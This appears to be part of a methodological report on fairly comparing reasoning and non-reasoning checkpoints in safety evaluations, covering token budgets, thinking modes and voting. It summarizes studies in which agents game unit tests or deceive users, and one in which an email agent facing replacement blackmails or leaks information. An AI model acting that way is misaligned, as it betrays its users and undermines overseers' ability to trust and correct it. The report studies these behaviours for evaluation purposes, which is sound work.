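When limited to 1,024 tokens, the thinking mode scored 7.3 points lower than the non-thinking mode, which used about a quarter as many tokens. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the thinking mode still scored slightly lower.

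Truncation alone could explain much of this. The report defines the budget as the maximum number of tokens the model may generate, and describes no step that forces an answer at the limit. The model wrote 1,272 tokens on average in its normal thinking mode, so a limit of 1,024 probably left many questions without an answer. If the truncated responses would otherwise have been correct as often as the rest, losing 19% of all responses would account for the whole fall from 76.0% to 61.6%. The result is therefore weak evidence of how good the model's reasoning is after 1,024 tokens.

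The Skywork developers also tried a gentler way to shorten reasoning, banning words such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm". This reduced the average length by 18% and accuracy by only 1.9 points. The method doesn't set an exact token count, but the model still finishes its reasoning by itself. It could distort measurements of dispositions, though, since the banned words may introduce the second thoughts that prevent misbehaviour.

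Ma, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, forced an answer at the token limit. They ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B in two modes. In the first, the model reasoned as usual. In the second, they supplied a finished thinking block containing one sentence, "Okay, I think I have finished thinking", and the model went straight to its written solution. When either mode reached the token budget, the software closed the thinking block if it was still open, then added "Final Answer:".

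At 700 tokens on the AMC 2023 mathematics competition, the mode without thinking scored 51.3 and the thinking mode scored 28.9. The mode without thinking generally did better below about 3,000 tokens, but for single answers the thinking mode did better at around 3,500. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the thinking mode led even at small budgets. Ma and colleagues think this is because skipping the thinking block saved few tokens on that benchmark.

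A likely reason for the reversal is that the model has no information about the limit. In thinking mode, it starts a long process of trying and checking approaches, and a cut at 700 tokens often comes before it has found anything. In non-thinking mode, it uses the same tokens to write a direct solution. When Gema and colleagues stated a budget in the prompt, as described earlier, the models could at least plan for it.

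Both modes use the same weights, so this experiment doesn't measure the effect of reasoning training. Ma and colleagues also tested Qwen-32B-Instruct, a non-reasoning model with the same architecture, but only without a token budget. Still, if a forced budget of 700 tokens can lower a model's score to 22 points below that of its own direct answers, a reasoning checkpoint could appear less capable than its predecessor simply because the evaluator interrupted it.

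### Scoring outputs that the limit cut off

When an evaluator sets a limit without forcing an answer, some outputs have no ending to score. Suppose a reasoning checkpoint receives 100 prompts, finishes 80 of its outputs, and shows the behaviour in 16 of those 80. Its measured rate depends on what the evaluator does with the other 20:

| Treatment of the 20 unfinished outputs | Calculation | Rate |
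|---|---|---|
| Count the behaviour as absent | 16/100 | 16% |
| Drop them | 16/80 | 20% |
| Count the behaviour as present | 36/100 | 36% |

If the non-reasoning checkpoint finishes all 100 outputs and shows the behaviour in 18, the reasoning checkpoint is 2 points better, 2 points worse or 18 points worse, depending only on the scoring decision.

With enough tokens to finish every output, this set would have given a rate between the lowest and highest figures, 16% and 36%. The gap between these bounds always equals the share of unfinished outputs, so a comparison with 1% unfinished is fairly safe, but one with 20% often isn't. Dropping unfinished outputs assumes that they resemble the finished ones, but they usually come from harder prompts, where a model may be more likely to cheat.

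An unfinished output can still contain the behaviour. If an agent deletes a failing test at its third step and runs out of tokens at its fortieth, the evaluator has already seen it game the task. The evaluator should score such runs first and calculate bounds only for runs that ended without showing the behaviour.

Forcing an answer eliminates missing answers but changes what the evaluator measures. Suppose the evaluator forces answers for the 20 unfinished outputs and 9 of them show the behaviour. The overall rate is then 25%, with 20% among natural answers and 45% among forced ones. Harder prompts or the forcing itself could explain the difference. Running those 20 prompts again with a much larger limit would help separate the two explanations.

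### A lead that came from finishing more often

*ThinkBit* (Sukthanker and Cameron, 2026) shows how much these scoring choices can matter. It compresses the weights of Qwen3 models to about two bits each, which saves memory but makes the models worse at reasoning. Small compressed models often fail to finish their reasoning, sometimes because they get stuck in loops, so the paper reports how often each model closes its thinking block as well as how often it is right.

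The table compares one of their versions of Qwen3-1.7B with Q2_K, a larger compressed version that was already available. The test was MATH-500, with four answers per problem and a limit of 32,000 tokens:

| Measure | ThinkBit version | Q2_K |
|---|---|---|
| Closed its thinking block | 86.0% | 56.0% |
| Correct, counting unfinished outputs as wrong | 46.7% | 41.9% |
| Correct among finished outputs | 54.2% | 74.7% |

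The ThinkBit version leads by about 5 points if unfinished outputs count as wrong, and trails by about 20 if the evaluator drops them. In a separate run with one greedy answer per problem, it led by 39.0% to 27.8%. When Sukthanker and Cameron then forced answers after 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 thinking tokens, the lead disappeared. At 4,000 tokens, for example, the scores were 43.4% and 43.2%. The ThinkBit version had led because it finished more traces, not because it solved problems better.

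Another comparison shows why dropping unfinished outputs is risky. After a further round of training, one ThinkBit checkpoint's accuracy on finished outputs rose from 53.9% to 61.7%, while the share of outputs it finished fell from 88.0% to 69.6%. When the researchers compared the two checkpoints' finished outputs problem by problem, the difference in accuracy was −0.5 points, with a margin of error of about 3 points. The later checkpoint had apparently failed to finish the harder problems, so its average covered an easier set.

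Like selecting outputs by length, this could make a reasoning checkpoint look unusually honest. Matching by problem would reveal this effect, provided both checkpoints finish at least some attempts on each problem.

These results also show that a cut can help. Q2_K, which tended to get stuck, scored 27.8% with a limit of 32,000 tokens and no forcing, but 41.4% when forced to answer after 1,000 tokens. The same cut lowered the score of the uncompressed model, which used its tokens well, from 90.2% to 74.2%.

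### Refusals under cuts and extensions

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on safety behaviour. It tests whether reasoning changes a model's decision to refuse or comply, using Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and gpt-oss-20b. The main test set had 2,500 harmful prompts, mostly attempts to trick the model, and 2,885 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Four automatic classifiers checked for refusals in the final answer only, not in the thinking block.

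They first trained a simple classifier to predict whether the model would refuse, using the network's internal state at the first token of the thinking block. Given one prompt that the model would refuse and one that it would answer, the classifier ranked them correctly 84% to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A similar classifier that saw only that token itself did barely better than chance in most models. The decision was therefore largely predictable before the model had written any visible reasoning.

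**Cuts.** For each prompt, the researchers sampled eight thinking traces and cut each one at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its natural length. From each cut they drew eight final answers. If q is the share of refusals among those eight, the continuation variance is the average over traces of

4q(1 − q)

This is 0 when all eight answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. One dissenting answer gives 0.44, and choosing answers by coin flip would give an average of 0.875. At the 20% cut, the average was below 0.2 for all four models, and it fell further at later cuts. The average would be 0.2 if a little under half the traces had one dissenting answer and the rest had none.

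Ri and colleagues conclude that later thinking rarely changes the decision set in the first fifth of the trace. The variance measure alone doesn't quite establish this, because it measures whether answers from the same cut agree with each other, not whether they match the answer the model would give after its full trace. A model that always refused at 20% and always complied at 100% would score 0 at both points.

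An appendix fills that gap by plotting the rates against the thinking budget. In most of the models, more thinking led to more compliance with both harmful and harmless prompts, but in gpt-oss-20b it led to more refusal of both. So although individual decisions were stable after a cut, the overall rate still depended on where the cut was made.

The researchers also forced the models to think past their natural stopping point by blocking the end marker until the extra budget was used up. Once a model had finished deliberating on whether to refuse, the extra tokens generally did not change its decision.

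**Thinking compared with no thinking.** They drew 32 answers per prompt with thinking and 32 without, and labeled each prompt by majority vote in each mode. The label stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the set of prompts. Thinking made Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning more compliant and gpt-oss-20b more likely to refuse, but it didn't make any model consistently better on both harmful and harmless prompts.

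A model's disposition can change considerably even if 70% of prompts keep the same label. If the other 30% all moved from refusal to compliance, the share of prompts that the model usually refuses would fall by 30 points. Majority labels can also exaggerate or hide changes. A drop from 17 refusals to 15 changes a prompt's label, but a drop from 32 to 17 does not. Ri and colleagues therefore also measured the average change in refusal rate and mostly reached the same conclusion, though Phi-4-Reasoning was a mild exception.

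The traces often look more deliberative than they are. In 15% to 34% of them, the text switched at least once between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. To test whether a switch affected the answer, the researchers sampled 100 final answers from the point just before it and 100 from just after. Between 71% and 92% of switches had no statistically significant effect. Most of the others moved the answers in the direction the text suggested, so real deliberation did occur, but it was rare.

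### Inserted words matter more than extra length

Ri and colleagues also tested SafeRemind, a method that inserts a reminder into the model's reasoning up to three times. The reminder tells the model to wait, think again, and consider whether the request involves harmful content. The results show how much a few inserted words can change:

| Model | Complied with harmful prompts, before → after | Refused harmless prompts, before → after |
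|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% → 80.8% | 6.0% → 11.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% → 32.5% | 21.2% → 44.9% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% → 33.3% | 38.5% → 70.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 26.5% → 21.3% | 44.9% → 49.2% |

The reminder changed refusal rates in every model, and greatly in two, while extra thinking tokens without inserted text had little effect. A bare "Wait" probably has a smaller effect than the reminder because it doesn't mention harm. But an evaluator who wants to change only the length of the reasoning should avoid inserting words, or test several phrases and check that they give similar refusal rates.

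### Longer forced reasoning under attack

Research from 2025 on resistance to attacks found that forcing a reasoning length had larger effects, both good and bad, than Ri and colleagues found. Longer reasoning often helped open models ignore malicious instructions planted in the text they were processing. But the benefit could reverse when the attacker could read the reasoning, or when the reasoning could do harm, for example by revealing a secret.

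These findings are compatible with stable refusals. Noticing that an instruction came from a web page rather than from the user may take some analysis, whereas many harmful requests are recognisable at once. The results also depend on which text is scored. An evaluator who scores the thinking block will tend to find more misbehaviour at longer budgets simply because there is more text in which it can occur. If each 1,000 tokens of reasoning has a 2% chance of revealing a password, 16,000 tokens will reveal it about 28% of the time, even if the model's final answers never do.

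### When forcing distorts a disposition

Forcing can affect only the outputs it is applied to. If the software forces 5% of outputs, the measured rate can differ from the rate without forcing by at most 5 percentage points, apart from sampling error. Ri and colleagues capped thinking at 16,384 tokens in their main evaluation and forced an answer when a model reached the cap. This happened in at most 0.88% of outputs, so it could have moved the results by less than a point. When the limit is generous enough that few outputs reach it, forcing an answer is harmless and better than leaving those outputs unfinished.

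When forcing a budget affects most outputs, the result depends on how early the reasoning determines the behaviour and on the instructions in the answer prompt. Refusal is one of the less risky cases because extending the reasoning barely changes it, but cutting the reasoning is riskier. For three of the four models that Ri and colleagues tested, a short budget would tend to make the reasoning checkpoint look better at refusing harmful requests and worse at helping with harmless ones. It would do the opposite for gpt-oss-20b. Their tests covered only refusals by open models of moderate size, so they don't show that reasoning determines early whether a model will deceive someone or exploit a scoring script.

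Cutting reasoning short, like any short token budget, makes misbehaviour that requires planning look rarer. It can make fabrication look more common, because making something up takes little planning. Suppose a checkpoint is halfway through checking a calculation when the software closes its thinking block and adds "Final Answer:". This prompt leaves little room to say that the work is unfinished, so the checkpoint may present a guess as its result. An evaluator could count that as dishonesty, although with more tokens the checkpoint might have found the right answer or admitted that it couldn't. An answer prompt that permits "I have not been able to determine this" would reduce the problem, and both checkpoints should receive the same prompt.

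Two tests that need little compute can show how much the procedure itself affects the result. In the first, the evaluator lets the reasoning checkpoint finish thinking naturally, then adds the answer prompt anyway. If the rate of misbehaviour differs from the rate in untouched outputs, the prompt caused the difference, since the amount of reasoning is the same. In the second, the evaluator cuts the reasoning at several nearby budgets, such as 900, 1,000 and 1,100 tokens. A disposition should hardly change over such a small range, so large jumps in the rate would suggest that the answers depend on exactly where the cut falls.

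## Switching reasoning off in both checkpoints

Allowing zero thinking tokens seems the simplest way to match two checkpoints, because the evaluator doesn't have to choose a budget or interrupt generation. The non-reasoning checkpoint runs as usual, and the reasoning checkpoint answers without a thinking block. Some models can't run this way, as the effort settings showed. In those that can, the visible answer may still contain reasoning, and training can change how much.

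### Three ways to switch reasoning off

Some hybrid models have a thinking mode and a non-thinking mode in one set of weights, and their developers provide a switch between the two. In Qwen3, the evaluator changes one option, and the chat template adds an empty thinking block to the end of the prompt. The model then continues as if it had already finished thinking. Qwen trained these models to answer in both modes, so their training included this kind of prompt.

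An evaluator can also add an empty thinking block by hand to a reasoning checkpoint that has no switch. The added text may be the same as Qwen's, but the checkpoint was probably trained little, if at all, to answer after an empty block. Ma and colleagues used a variant of this method, the one-sentence thinking block described earlier.

The strictest method is to require the answer at the first token. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) did this when studying the internal workings of two open models. They began each response with the tag that introduces a numerical estimate, so the model had to produce the number next.

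| Method | Familiar to the reasoning checkpoint? | Room to reason before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's template switch | Yes, in a hybrid model | As much as the token limit allows |
| Empty block added by hand | Usually not | As much as the token limit allows |
| Answer demanded at the first token | Usually not | None |

Only the last method gives both checkpoints the same room to reason, but it works only for behaviour that fits into a token or two, such as a multiple-choice letter. An evaluator can't use it to find out whether an agent tampers with tests. The other two methods still let the model reason in its answer, so "reasoning off" doesn't fully describe an inference policy.

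### Reasoning outside the thinking block

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, measured how much reasoning remains when a hybrid model's thinking is off. They compared Qwen3-8B with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary instruction-tuned model, on two mathematics benchmarks and a set of graduate-level science questions (GPQA). Each cell gives accuracy and average output length:

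| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B, thinking off | Qwen3-8B, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 59.9%, 703 tokens | 82.9%, 958 tokens | 92.8%, 4,384 tokens |
| AIME 2024 | 6.7%, 1,729 tokens | 24.0%, 4,062 tokens | 63.3%, 11,395 tokens |
| GPQA | 30.2%, 775 tokens | 47.9%, 1,365 tokens | 59.1%, 7,451 tokens |

With thinking off, Qwen3-8B still wrote 2.3 times as many tokens as the instruction-tuned model on AIME. On MATH-500, it used words such as "wait" and "hmm" 646 times, while the instruction-tuned model never used them. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B used them 83,703 times, so turning thinking off removes most of this behaviour.

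The two models belong to different generations, so better pretraining could explain much of the gap in accuracy. The baseline is also uncertain, because another table in the paper lists Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at 75.4% on MATH-500 rather than 59.9%.

In a more controlled experiment, Wang and colleagues avoided the difference in model generation by training three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 80,000 examples each. One was trained only on answers with thinking, one only on direct answers, and the hybrid on a mixture. On MATH-500 with thinking off, the hybrid generated 2,971 tokens and scored 77.4%, while the direct-answer version generated 430 tokens and scored 53.1%. The gap in tokens was much smaller on AIME, where the hybrid generated 854 and the direct-answer version 583. Training on thinking examples therefore changed the hybrid's answers even with thinking off.

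The size of this leak depends on how developers train the hybrid. A later table gives 1,086 tokens on MATH-500 instead of 2,971 for what appears to be the same mixture. Training first on thinking examples and then on a larger mixture reduced that to 586 tokens with almost the same accuracy. Two hybrid checkpoints with identical switches can therefore do quite different amounts of reasoning with thinking off.

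Wang and colleagues also used gpt-oss-20b to check the answers for reasoning, and it flagged it in 92% to 100% of Qwen3's outputs with thinking off. This is weaker evidence of a leak, since an ordinary worked solution would also count as reasoning, and the published classifications don't include an instruction-tuned model for comparison.

### Thinking that returns during training

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, found that further training can increase the leak in a hybrid model, even if thinking stays off throughout. They used reinforcement learning to train three Qwen3 models on mathematics problems, rewarding only a correct final answer. They then tested them on 90 AIME problems with thinking off and a limit of 32,768 tokens.

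Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.43. With thinking on, the original model had scored 0.74 and written more than 16,000 tokens per answer. The trained models moved part of the way towards that behaviour:

| Model | Tokens per answer | Reflection words per answer | Think win rate after training | Activation shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2,700 → 7,200 | 1.3 → 13.0 | 94% | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3,000 → 6,300 | 2.1 → 9.5 | 86% | 0.40 |
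| Qwen3-1.7B | 2,500 → 4,700 | 1.2 → 3.3 | 84% | 0.21 |

The think win rate measures how closely answers resemble text from the thinking mode. The original model processes each answer y twice, once after a prompt with thinking on and once after a prompt with thinking off, and assigns a probability to every token both times. The answer's score is the average difference in log probability:

s(y) = (1/|y|) · Σₜ [log p(yₜ | thinking on, y₁…yₜ₋₁) − log p(yₜ | thinking off, y₁…yₜ₋₁)]

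A token with a probability of 0.30 after the first prompt and 0.25 after the second adds log(0.30/0.25), or about 0.18, to the sum. The win rate is the chance that a random answer from the trained model scores higher than a random thinking-off answer from the original model. It would be 50% if training had changed nothing, and the original model's own thinking text reaches 100%. A small shift in every answer can produce a high win rate if the original scores are close together, so a 94% win rate doesn't mean the model moved 94% of the way.

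The activation shift is a better measure of distance. Activations are the lists of numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next. Zhu and colleagues ran a fixed set of answers through the original model with thinking on and off, and took the difference between the average activations as the direction v. They then ran the same answers through the trained and original models, both with thinking off, to get the change caused by training, δ. The shift is

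α = (δ · v) / ‖v‖²

A value of 1 means training moved the activations along v by the full difference between the two modes, so Qwen3-8B's activations moved 56% of the way. They also moved about as far perpendicular to v, so training did more than bring back the thinking mode.

### Exchanging activations

Longer answers and shifted activations could accompany the improvement without causing it. To test this, Zhu and colleagues undid the part of the shift related to thinking and checked whether the gain in accuracy survived. The procedure had three steps:

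1. Using only the original model, they found eight directions in each layer that captured the main differences between thinking and non-thinking activations.
2. They let the trained Qwen3-8B write an answer while the original model processed the same tokens.
3. In every layer except the last, they replaced the trained model's values along those eight directions with the original model's and left everything else alone.

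| Model writing the answers, with thinking off | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.189 |
| Trained | 0.411 |
| Trained, with the eight thinking directions replaced | 0.244 |
| Trained, with the eight directions of greatest general variation replaced | 0.361 |
| Trained, with eight random directions replaced | 0.417 |

Training raised accuracy by 0.222. Replacing the trained model's values along the eight thinking directions with the original model's removed 0.167 of that gain, or 75%, and shortened answers from about 7,000 tokens to 4,200. The reverse exchange, which gave the original model the trained model's values, transferred half of the gain. Replacing only the average direction removed 22%, no more than the general-variation control did, so the result depends on using all eight directions.

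With 180 answers per row, each accuracy has a margin of error of around 6 or 7 points, so the 75% is approximate. But a separate experiment supports the same explanation. When the researchers tripled the change in the weights, accuracy rose to 0.72, close to the thinking mode's 0.74. About half of the answers then contained the marker that closes a thinking block, although the model had never opened one. With thinking off, the original model produced that marker in none of its 1,260 answers.

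The reward may favour thinking indirectly, even though it doesn't score thinking itself. Among answers to the same question, correct ones resembled thinking text slightly more than wrong ones, so rewarding correctness pushed the model towards its thinking mode.

With thinking off, an evaluator would record zero thinking tokens for both of these Qwen3-8B checkpoints, even though one wrote 2.7 times as many tokens as the other. If the later checkpoint also deceived more, the cause could be a new disposition or an old disposition of the thinking mode that now appears with thinking off. Comparing the later checkpoint with the original model's thinking mode would help, because a deception rate between those of the original's two modes would fit leakage from the thinking mode.

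The study measured only mathematics, and its models could already reason at length before the extra training. Developers usually train reasoning with thinking on, which may leak more or less than the study's training did.

### SIGMA with thinking on and off

In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) tested a model's dispositions with thinking on and off, before and after training. They had Qwen 3.6-27B write ethical dilemmas from a document describing desired behaviour, then trained one copy by supervised fine-tuning and another by reinforcement learning. This is safety training rather than ordinary reasoning training, but both copies were trained with thinking on, so the comparison has the same problem.

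Each cell gives the score with thinking on, then off:

| Test | Original | Fine-tuned | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic Misalignment, unethical actions (lower is better) | 79.1 → 84.0 | 3.8 → 38.4 | 9.0 → 32.5 |
| AgentHarm, harmful tasks (lower is better) | 22.6 → 22.4 | 14.8 → 9.5 | 14.9 → 12.3 |
| AgentHarm, harmless tasks (higher is better) | 76.6 → 77.9 | 76.7 → 66.4 | 76.9 → 75.1 |
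| InstrumentalEval, power-seeking (lower is better) | 56.6 → 17.1 | 19.7 → 6.6 | 28.9 → 3.9 |
| SycophancyEval, truthfulness (higher is better) | 84.2 → 70.5 | 86.3 → 72.4 | 85.9 → 71.1 |

In Agentic Misalignment, an email agent that is about to be replaced can resort to blackmail, leaking information or letting someone die. Fine-tuning lowered the rate of such actions by 75.3 points with thinking on and 45.6 points with thinking off. Reinforcement learning lowered it by 70.1 and 51.5 points, respectively. Testing only with thinking off would therefore show a large effect of training but understate it.

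On AgentHarm, by contrast, the fine-tuned copy's advantage on harmful tasks grew from 7.8 points to 12.9 when thinking was off. But the fine-tuned copy also completed fewer harmless tasks, which suggests it had become less willing or less able to act at all. Its combined score for both kinds of task fell slightly below the original model's, 76.6 to 77.7.

On InstrumentalEval, the original model's power-seeking score fell from 56.6 to 17.1 with thinking off, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to more refusals. A model that refuses to take part in a scenario can't pursue power in it, so the lower score is poor evidence of a safer disposition. Evaluators should report refusals separately when they compare modes.

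Averages can also hide changes in opposite directions. With thinking off, the original model blackmailed less often (84.0%, down from 92.3%) but leaked information more often (89.7%, up from 73.3%).

### A weakness that persisted in both modes

Switching off thinking made little difference in Pradhan and Goley's experiment. Models read a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as a company's customer retention rate, and then gave their own estimate. In some versions, one source supported its claim with impossible statistics, such as an analyst reporting a margin of error of 0.03 percentage points from data on 2,400 customer accounts.

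The researchers measured how far the estimate moved towards that source. If y is the model's estimate, a the source's number and c the average of the other sources, the index is

(y − c) / (a − c)

An index of 0 means the model followed the other sources, and 1 means it adopted the dissenting number. If the others average 80%, the dissenter claims 50%, and the model answers 65%, the index is 0.5.

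They tested four hybrid models in both modes. The table shows how much the index rose when the dissenting source described a plausible method with valid statistics instead of making a bare claim:

| Model | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.24 | 0.11 |

Impossible statistics were nearly as persuasive as valid ones. Pradhan and Goley say the two indices were within 0.03 of each other for every model in both modes, although another of their tables gives 0.64 and 0.72 for Sonnet. Even a gap of 0.08 is small, given that Sonnet identified the impossible margin of error every time when asked to review only that claim.

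This test allows less hidden reasoning than a mathematics problem. The prompt required the estimate before the explanation, so with thinking off the explanation could not affect the estimate. The weakness therefore occurs with or without a long chain of thought.

To see the effect of training, the researchers tested Olmo 3 at four training stages, all with thinking on. Its ability to tell valid from impossible statistics barely improved, from 0.02 to 0.06 on the index, while its ability to tell a suitable method from irrelevant jargon rose from 0.44 to 0.61. Testing the model with thinking off could show whether the second improvement depends on thinking, but Olmo 3 has no switch for this.

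### Changed weights or an unfamiliar condition

Comparing checkpoints with reasoning off can be read as isolating what training changed in the weights. This reading is most convincing for hybrid checkpoints with a trained switch and answers of similar length. SIGMA's remaining gap of 45.6 points is good evidence of this kind, provided the fine-tuned copy didn't move its reasoning into the visible text.

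Alternatively, the comparison may test the reasoning checkpoint in a condition it was not trained for. This is the more likely problem when the evaluator adds an empty block by hand. It can also affect hybrids if, as with SIGMA, the latest training always had thinking on. A high rate of misbehaviour might then mean only that the checkpoint had never learned to apply its safety training without thinking first.

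Even in a familiar condition, a test with thinking off can miss a real change in disposition. The fine-tuned SIGMA copy learned to discuss sections of its guidance in its thinking block. The weights still store that habit when the block is empty, but it can't affect behaviour in the usual way. A gap that persists with thinking off is therefore stronger evidence of a change than the absence of a gap is of no change.

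Switching thinking off skews the comparison in the same way as a short token budget. If misbehaviour takes planning, the reasoning checkpoint looks better than it is, but if reflection prevents misbehaviour, it looks worse. For refusals, the direction of the effect varies by model.

An evaluator could test whether unfamiliarity with the off mode explains a result by briefly fine-tuning a copy of each checkpoint on short, direct answers to harmless, unrelated questions, then testing again with thinking off. If unfamiliarity caused the fine-tuned SIGMA copy's 38.4% rate of unethical actions, the rate should fall towards the 3.8% measured with thinking on, but it should stay near 38.4% if the model needs to think to behave well.

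The evaluator would need to check that the rate with thinking on was still about 3.8%, since the extra fine-tuning could weaken the safety training. The evaluator would also need to confirm that answers had stayed short. Training the model to imitate short answers is safer here than reinforcement learning, which could bring the thinking back, as it did in Qwen3-8B.

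## Giving the non-reasoning checkpoint more samples

An evaluator can match compute by letting the non-reasoning checkpoint answer each task several times instead of restricting the reasoning checkpoint. If the reasoning checkpoint writes 6,000 tokens per task and the non-reasoning one writes 300, the non-reasoning checkpoint can give 20 answers for the same number of tokens. Matching FLOPs would allow a similar number of samples if the samples share the prompt computation, and matching elapsed time would allow many more. The method is appealing because both checkpoints answer as they were trained to, without having their reasoning cut off or being given an empty thinking block.

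The temperature has to be above 0, since greedy decoding would normally produce the same answer 20 times. The evaluator also needs a rule for turning the 20 answers into one result. Changing the rule can move the measured rate of a behaviour from almost 0% to almost 100% on the same samples.

### Average, majority vote and "at least one"

Suppose a checkpoint deceives the user in 30% of its answers to a prompt, and the evaluator draws nine independent answers. The probability that exactly k of them are deceptive is

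P(X = k) = C(9, k) · 0.3ᵏ · 0.7⁹⁻ᵏ

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of nine. The evaluator can combine the nine answers in several ways:

| Combining rule | Calculation | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average | expected value of X/9 | 30% |
| Majority vote | P(X ≥ 5) | 9.9% |
| At least one | 1 − 0.7⁹ | 96% |

Averaging leaves the expected rate at 30% for any number of samples, and extra samples only make the estimate more precise. Its standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate, is √(0.3 × 0.7/n), or about 46 percentage points for one sample and 15 for nine. Averaging therefore measures the disposition as defined at the start, but it does not close a behavioural gap caused by longer reasoning. The hypothetical pair that fake test results on 10% and 25% of tasks would still be 15 points apart after the evaluator matched their tokens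 this way.

A majority vote measures how often deception is the checkpoint's most common response in a batch of nine. An "at least one" rule measures how often a batch contains any deception. Both can be useful, but neither measures how often a single answer is deceptive.

### Votes depend on the rate for each prompt

An evaluator can't calculate the effect of voting from the average rate alone. Suppose the same 30% average comes from two types of prompt, with deception rates of 10% and 70%:

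| Prompts | Share of prompts | Average | Majority of nine | At least one of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rate | two-thirds | 10% | 0.1% | 61% |
| High-rate | one-third | 70% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| All | | 30% | 30% | 74% |

Voting nearly eliminates deception on the low-rate prompts and raises it from 70% to 90% on the high-rate ones. These changes happen to cancel, so the overall rate stays at 30%, whereas applying the binomial formula to that average would predict a fall to 9.9%. If the two types of prompt were equally common, voting would raise the average from 40% to 45%, but the formula would predict a fall to 27%.

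Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, treat each problem as having a fixed probability p that a sampled answer is correct. As the number of samples grows, the probability that the majority is correct moves towards 1 if p is above 0.5 and towards 0 if it is below, quickly when p is extreme and slowly when it is near 0.5. The same arithmetic applies to deception. If each sample has a 45% chance of being deceptive, a majority vote over 101 samples is still deceptive about 16% of the time.

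With enough samples, voting rounds each prompt's rate to 0 or 1, so a prompt with 51% deception counts the same as one with 99%. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) deliberately uses a similar cut-off in its "directional alignment" score, which checks whether a model and a group of people fall on the same side of 50% in each scenario. The paper describes this agreement as necessary but not sufficient for the model to match the people's distribution of choices.

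*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) shows that voting can raise average accuracy while lowering expected accuracy on most questions. Bahuguna drew 64 answers per question from two small non-reasoning models on 198 graduate-level science questions. Compared with a single answer, voting lowered expected accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. The largest drops on individual questions were 47 points for Qwen and 46 for Llama, while a few questions gained as much as 66 and 70 points, respectively.

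The shares of harmed questions count even very small drops in accuracy, so they overstate how often voting does serious harm. But the same pattern would matter in a safety test, because a nearly unchanged average could include some prompts where voting removed misbehaviour and others where it made misbehaviour almost certain.

### Voted safety scores

Majority voting has improved safety scores without any change to the weights. *SafeLawBench* (2025), a safety benchmark, compared single answers with majority votes for 20 models and found that voting raised the average scores of 18. Vicuna-7B, whose answers varied most, improved most, while the scores of models with consistent answers barely changed. Vicuna-13B's score fell by 0.6%, which the researchers attribute to low accuracy combined with high variation.

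The researchers conclude that voting can make models safer. That is reasonable for a product that votes before answering, but an evaluator who used voting to compare checkpoints would credit the model with the effect of the vote. A non-reasoning checkpoint whose answers vary a lot would also gain more from voting than a consistent one.

*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) avoids some of this confusion by keeping two measurements. Its self-consistency experiment scores safety on the majority answer and also records the share of individual samples that were correct before the vote. The experiment drew 20 samples per question from most models, five from DeepSeek-V3.2 and three from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. A vote over three samples can produce a different rate from a vote over 20, even when the checkpoints are identical,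 so the share before the vote is the safer basis for comparing checkpoints' dispositions.

### Best-of-n measures the scorer too

Because best-of-n keeps the answer that the scorer rates highest, the result depends on how the scorer treats the behaviour. The scorer is often a reward model, a model trained to predict which answers people prefer. If p is the deception rate on a prompt:

| Scorer | Chance that the selected answer is deceptive | With p = 30% and n = 9 |
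|---|---|---|
| Always prefers deceptive answers | 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ | 96% |
| Ignores deception | p | 30% |
| Always prefers honest answers | pⁿ | 0.002% |

Drawing more samples can raise the measured rate of misbehaviour even when the scorer isn't designed to select for it. Suppose a non-reasoning checkpoint solves a coding task honestly in 10% of attempts, games the unit tests in 5%, and fails them in the other 85%. The scorer runs the tests and picks at random among the programs that pass. With 16 attempts, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.85¹⁶, or 93%. On average, a third of the passing programs are gamed, so the scorer selects a gamed program 31% of the time, compared with 5% for a single attempt. The rate rises because the scorer can't distinguish a gamed pass from an honest one.

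There is a standard limit on how far best-of-n can move a model from its ordinary behaviour. It uses the KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. If π is the checkpoint's ordinary distribution over answers and πₙ is the distribution after selection, the KL divergence is the average of log(πₙ(y)/π(y)) over the selected answers y, and

KL(πₙ ‖ π) ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

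For n = 16, the limit is 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84, using natural logarithms. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula is only an upper bound on the divergence, although earlier papers often gave it as the exact value. In the paper's example, a model gives one of two answers with equal probability and the scorer rates one of them higher. The true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, however many samples the evaluator draws, while the formula's value keeps growing.

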